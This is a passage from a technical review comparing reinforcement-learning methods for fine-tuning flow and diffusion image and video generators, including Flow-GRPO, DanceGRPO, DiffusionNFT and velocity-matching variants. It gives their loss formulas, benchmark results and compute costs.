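2. Count the giraffes in each finished image with an object detector. The reward is 1 minus the counting error divided by the requested number, so three giraffes earn 0.75.
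3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Recompute each step's log-probability under the current parameters, form the importance ratio $\rho_t$ and apply PPO's clipped objective.
5. Subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model and update the parameters.

For this sampler, the KL divergence at each step is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^{2} \big\|v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2,$$

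where $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's velocity.

| | DDPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Action | the next, slightly cleaner image | the same |
| Reward | only for the finished image | the same |
| Importance ratios | one per step, clipped | the same |
| Source of randomness | the model's standard sampler | noise added for training |
| Baseline for the reward | running statistics for each prompt | the mean of 24 images for the prompt |
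| KL penalty | none | $\beta = 0.04$ for object and text tasks, 0.01 for PickScore |
| Steps in training and in use | 50 and 50 | 10 and 40 |

Cutting the number of sampling steps during training from 40 to 10 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images look worse, but the update depends only on which images in a group are better. Cutting to five steps brought no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

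### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first used GenEval-style prompts specifying objects, counts, colours and positions. The second was to generate signs with a given text, and the reward was the share of characters rendered correctly. The third used PickScore as the reward. They trained with LoRA on 24 A800 GPUs.

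The table also includes DeQA, a separate measure of visible image defects, on which the original model scored 4.07.

| Task | Original | No KL penalty | KL penalty | DeQA, no penalty | DeQA, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

These results help answer whether a KL penalty does anything that early stopping doesn't, which Black and colleagues doubted. On GenEval, the model trained with the penalty took longer to reach the same score as the one trained without it, but only the penalised model kept its image quality. On PickScore, training without the penalty didn't lower DeQA, but the images converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

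Most of the GenEval gain came from the tasks where the original model was worst. Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99 on spatial positions and from 0.50 to 0.95 on counting. The skills partly carried over to new cases. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13% before training.

GenEval scores images with an object detector, and the training reward relied on the same kind of detection, so some of the gain could come from fitting the detector. T2I-CompBench++ is a better check because it has different objects and relations. On that benchmark, the same model's score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, but its colour score rose only from 0.80 to 0.84 and its texture score fell slightly. The improvement in placing objects is therefore real, but the GenEval score of 0.95 doesn't mean the model follows every kind of prompt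 almost perfectly.

Improving one ability can also harm another. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the published Flow-GRPO models on all three tasks. The model trained on PickScore scored 0.54 on GenEval, below the original model's 0.63.

Flow-GRPO also beat reward-weighted regression, ordinary fine-tuning on the best image of each group, and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse images. Even the strongest versions of these baselines collected images with a model up to 40 updates old, so the methods also differ in how recent their images are, as they did in Black and colleagues' test of reward-weighted regression.

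### DanceGRPO and its comparison with DDPO

In the same month, May 2025, Xue, Wu and colleagues presented a very similar method in *DanceGRPO*. They also convert flow models to random sampling, but keep the noise level constant and apply the method to ordinary diffusion models and video generators as well. They leave out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their runs. To save computation, they skip a random 40% of the denoising steps in each update.

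All images for a prompt start from the same noise. With different starting noises, video training became unstable and the models exploited flaws in the reward. Sharing the noise makes comparisons within a group fairer, because no image can score higher just because of its starting noise.

DanceGRPO is one of the few GRPO papers that compare directly against DDPO. It used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained separate models on version 2.1 of the Human Preference Score (HPS) and on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

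| Method | HPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO), online version | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

DDPO achieved 46% of DanceGRPO's gain on HPS and 31% on the CLIP score. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to DDPO becoming unstable on more than about 100 prompts, but that limit is too low, because Black and colleagues trained it on 398. Xue and colleagues say they always trained on more than 10,000 prompts. If that includes the DDPO runs, DDPO made moderate progress on a large prompt set without collapsing. The size of DanceGRPO's lead could still depend on how many images each method scored and how the DDPO runs normalised rewards.

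ReFL, which follows the reward's gradient, came close to DanceGRPO on both measures. So DanceGRPO's results give little reason to avoid reward gradients when they are available. Xue and colleagues object to ReFL on practical grounds, because it needs a differentiable reward and too much memory for video.

The choice of reward still matters in experiments on FLUX.1. When Xue and colleagues trained on HPS alone, HPS rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but the GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561, and they describe the resulting images as unnaturally "oily". Adding the CLIP score to the reward gave a smaller HPS gain, to 0.343, and raised GenEval to 0.687. They normalise each reward separately and add the resulting advantages, so a reward with larger values can't dominate the other.

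### MixGRPO: randomness in only some steps

MixGRPO, from July 2025, makes only some denoising steps random and leaves the rest deterministic. Deterministic steps have no step probability, so the policy gradient covers only the random ones. If four of ten steps are random, an update trains on four steps per image, and the differences between images come from those four. Zheng and colleagues credit MixGRPO with better efficiency but object that training still depends on the sampler, because the program has to generate and store the random steps it later trains on.

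### Training on finished images

The alternative returns to ordinary flow-matching training. It generates an image with any sampler, scores it, and discards the trajectory. It then mixes the finished image with new noise and trains the network on the result, using the same velocity target as in pretraining, $v_{\mathrm{tgt}} = \epsilon - x_0$. This leaves open how to use the reward, particularly for bad images.

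DiffusionNFT converts each reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image of average quality for its prompt. It then defines two velocities that lie on opposite sides of the velocity $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ of the model that generated the images:

$$v^{+} = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}), \qquad v^{-} = v_{\mathrm{old}} - \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

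The loss for one image is

$$r\,\|v^{+} - v_{\mathrm{tgt}}\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^{-} - v_{\mathrm{tgt}}\|^2.$$

A good image trains $v^+$ to move towards the target, which moves $v_\theta$ the same way. A bad image mostly trains $v^-$, and because $v^-$ is the mirror image of $v^+$, this pushes $v_\theta$ away from the target. Write $A = 2r - 1$, which runs from −1 to 1 and works like an advantage. For a single image, the loss is smallest at

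$$v_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{A}{\beta}\,(v_{\mathrm{tgt}} - v_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

Suppose the old velocity is 1.0, the target is 1.4 and $\beta = 1$. The prediction moves to 1.2 for a good image with $A = 0.5$ and to 0.8 for a bad one with $A = -0.5$.

This push is essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately. Their method also needs the image-generating model to change slowly, so after each iteration its parameters move only part of the way towards the newly trained ones. Moving them all the way gave fast early progress and then instability, while moving them only a tenth of the way made learning slow.

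Advantage-weighted matching (AWM) uses a simpler loss. As *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* presents it, AWM multiplies the usual flow-matching loss by the advantage and adds a penalty for leaving the original model:

$$A\,\|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{tgt}}\|^2 + \beta\,\|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2.$$

AWM treats the flow-matching loss as an estimate of the image's log-likelihood, the same approximation that Black and colleagues criticised in reward-weighted regression. But AWM weights the loss by advantages, which can be negative, and trains on images from the current model.

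Reward-based velocity matching (RVM), from August 2026, drops the likelihood interpretation. It keeps AWM's two terms but lets the experimenter choose the second velocity, called the anchor, and its weight. Some choices give exactly the gradient of AWM or DiffusionNFT. For DiffusionNFT, the anchor is the slowly changing model's velocity, with weight $\beta - A$.

This weight explains an advantage of DiffusionNFT. When $A$ is negative, the matching term rewards the network for moving ever further from the target, so something has to stop it. In DiffusionNFT, the two terms' weights always add up to $\beta$, so the loss has a minimum even for the worst image. With AWM's constant weight and $A = -0.5$, the loss in the example has a minimum at 0.6 when $\beta = 1$, if the original model also predicts 1.0, but no minimum when $\beta = 0.5$. RVM's developers prove that their loss has a well-defined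 minimum if the average weight stays positive at every noisy image. But their default video runs use no anchor, and the rewards average zero within each group, so the proof doesn't cover those runs. The runs are probably stable because they are small and short.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | a random sampler and stored trajectories | fast deterministic samplers during training |
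| DiffusionNFT | finished images and a slowly changing copy of the model | the policy gradient, and importance ratios that correct for older images |
| AWM | finished images from the current model | exact step probabilities, for an approximate image likelihood |
| RVM | finished images and, optionally, an anchor | any estimate of likelihood, and a guaranteed minimum if there is no anchor |

Training on finished images also avoids a source of noise. A trajectory method effectively trains the network towards the velocity implied by the sampler's random step. With Flow-GRPO's settings at $t = 0.5$ and steps of 0.1, the sampler's noise shifts each element of this velocity by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.8. For comparison, each element of the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ has a typical size of about 1.4 if the latents have unit variance. Re-noised images have random targets too,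 but their randomness doesn't depend on the sampler's steps.

### Speed and quality with the same rewards

Zheng and colleagues compared DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO on four tasks, training both methods on the same single reward in each task. DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast in wall-clock time. It reached a GenEval score of 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000.

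DiffusionNFT started from a lower score because it trained without classifier-free guidance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it, and training raised the unguided score above 0.63. Leaving out guidance also halves the number of network evaluations per step, which probably accounts for part of the speed-up.

In He and colleagues' GenEval runs without a penalty, DiffusionNFT reached about the same score as GRPO in a fifth of the updates, but its images lost more quality and diversity. Training with reward gradients likewise led to both faster learning and faster overoptimisation.

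Zheng and colleagues reduced this problem by training on five rewards. The resulting model scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy, and it improved on three quality measures that weren't used in training. This is useful to anyone who wants one good model, but it isn't a fair comparison with Flow-GRPO, because each Flow-GRPO model was trained on only one reward.

The same caution applies to the image results for velocity matching. RVM scored 0.95 on text rendering, compared with 0.92 for Flow-GRPO, and also did better on the five other measures. But RVM was trained on text accuracy together with three preference or matching scores, while the Flow-GRPO figures are identical to those that Zheng and colleagues published for a model trained on text accuracy alone. RVM's developers took all the baseline scores in this comparison from an earlier paper by Choi and colleagues and didn't rerun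 the methods.

Their video experiments give a better-matched comparison because RVM, DiffusionNFT and a related method called reinforce adjoint matching (RAM) all used the same mixture of rewards on SkyReels, a model that animates still images. The table gives the overall scores on VBench, a test suite for video generators.

| Method | Wan2.1, text to video | SkyReels, image to video |
|---|---|---|
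| Original model, no guidance | 76.02 | 81.68 |
| Original model, with guidance | 83.10 | 82.12 |
| Flow-GRPO | 75.91 | 77.97 |
| DiffusionNFT | 82.95 | 86.16 |
| RAM | 81.95 | 86.61 |
| RVM | 84.13 | 86.27 |

On SkyReels, the three methods that train on finished videos are within half a point of one another. On Wan2.1, only RVM beat the original model with guidance, although the trained models don't need guidance in use. Flow-GRPO ended below the unguided original in both columns. Since Flow-GRPO clearly works on images, this probably reflects the settings of these runs more than the method.

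With batches of 256 videos on Wan2.1, an iteration took an estimated 5.8 GPU-hours for RVM, 13.5 for Flow-GRPO and 14.5 for DanceGRPO, so the other two methods used 2.3 and 2.5 times as much compute as RVM. The paper also reports that RVM used 11.8 times less compute than DanceGRPO in total, but this figure is based on an extrapolated DanceGRPO run with more iterations and twice as many videos in each.

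None of this protects against a bad reward. When RVM trained Wan2.1 only on a standard set of video rewards, including one for motion quality, the videos became almost still, and VBench's measure of movement fell from 54 to 3. That measure rose to 75 after the developers added two preference scores and a reward that measures motion directly, and dropped the visual quality reward.

### Which baselines researchers use now

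Flow-GRPO has become the standard baseline for policy gradients on flow models. Savani and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both compared it with their 2026 methods, which score individual steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a March 2026 survey, describes rapid growth in related work since mid-2025, which now covers video, speech enhancement, 3D generation and robot control.

By the second half of 2026, DiffusionNFT had joined it. *MeanFlowNFT* (July 2026) adapts DiffusionNFT's loss to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer interval. The August paper on velocity matching compares RVM with Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO, DiffusionNFT, RAM and AWM. It cites DDPO as the origin of the trajectory-based approach but doesn't run it. Two papers are weak evidence of what the whole field does, but they are consistent with the choice of baselines earlier in the year.

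Researchers still use DDPO in experiments on older or smaller models. Xue and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two other groups, Lee and Ye, and Sheng and colleagues, ran it on version 1.5 but switched to DanceGRPO and MixGRPO for the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1. No study discussed here reports running plain DDPO on FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Running DDPO on a flow model requires making the model's sampler random. Adding a group baseline and a KL penalty then gives Flow-GRPO, so the distinction between the two methods is partly one of naming. A run with the random sampler but DDPO's running averages would show how much the newer parts contribute on a large model.
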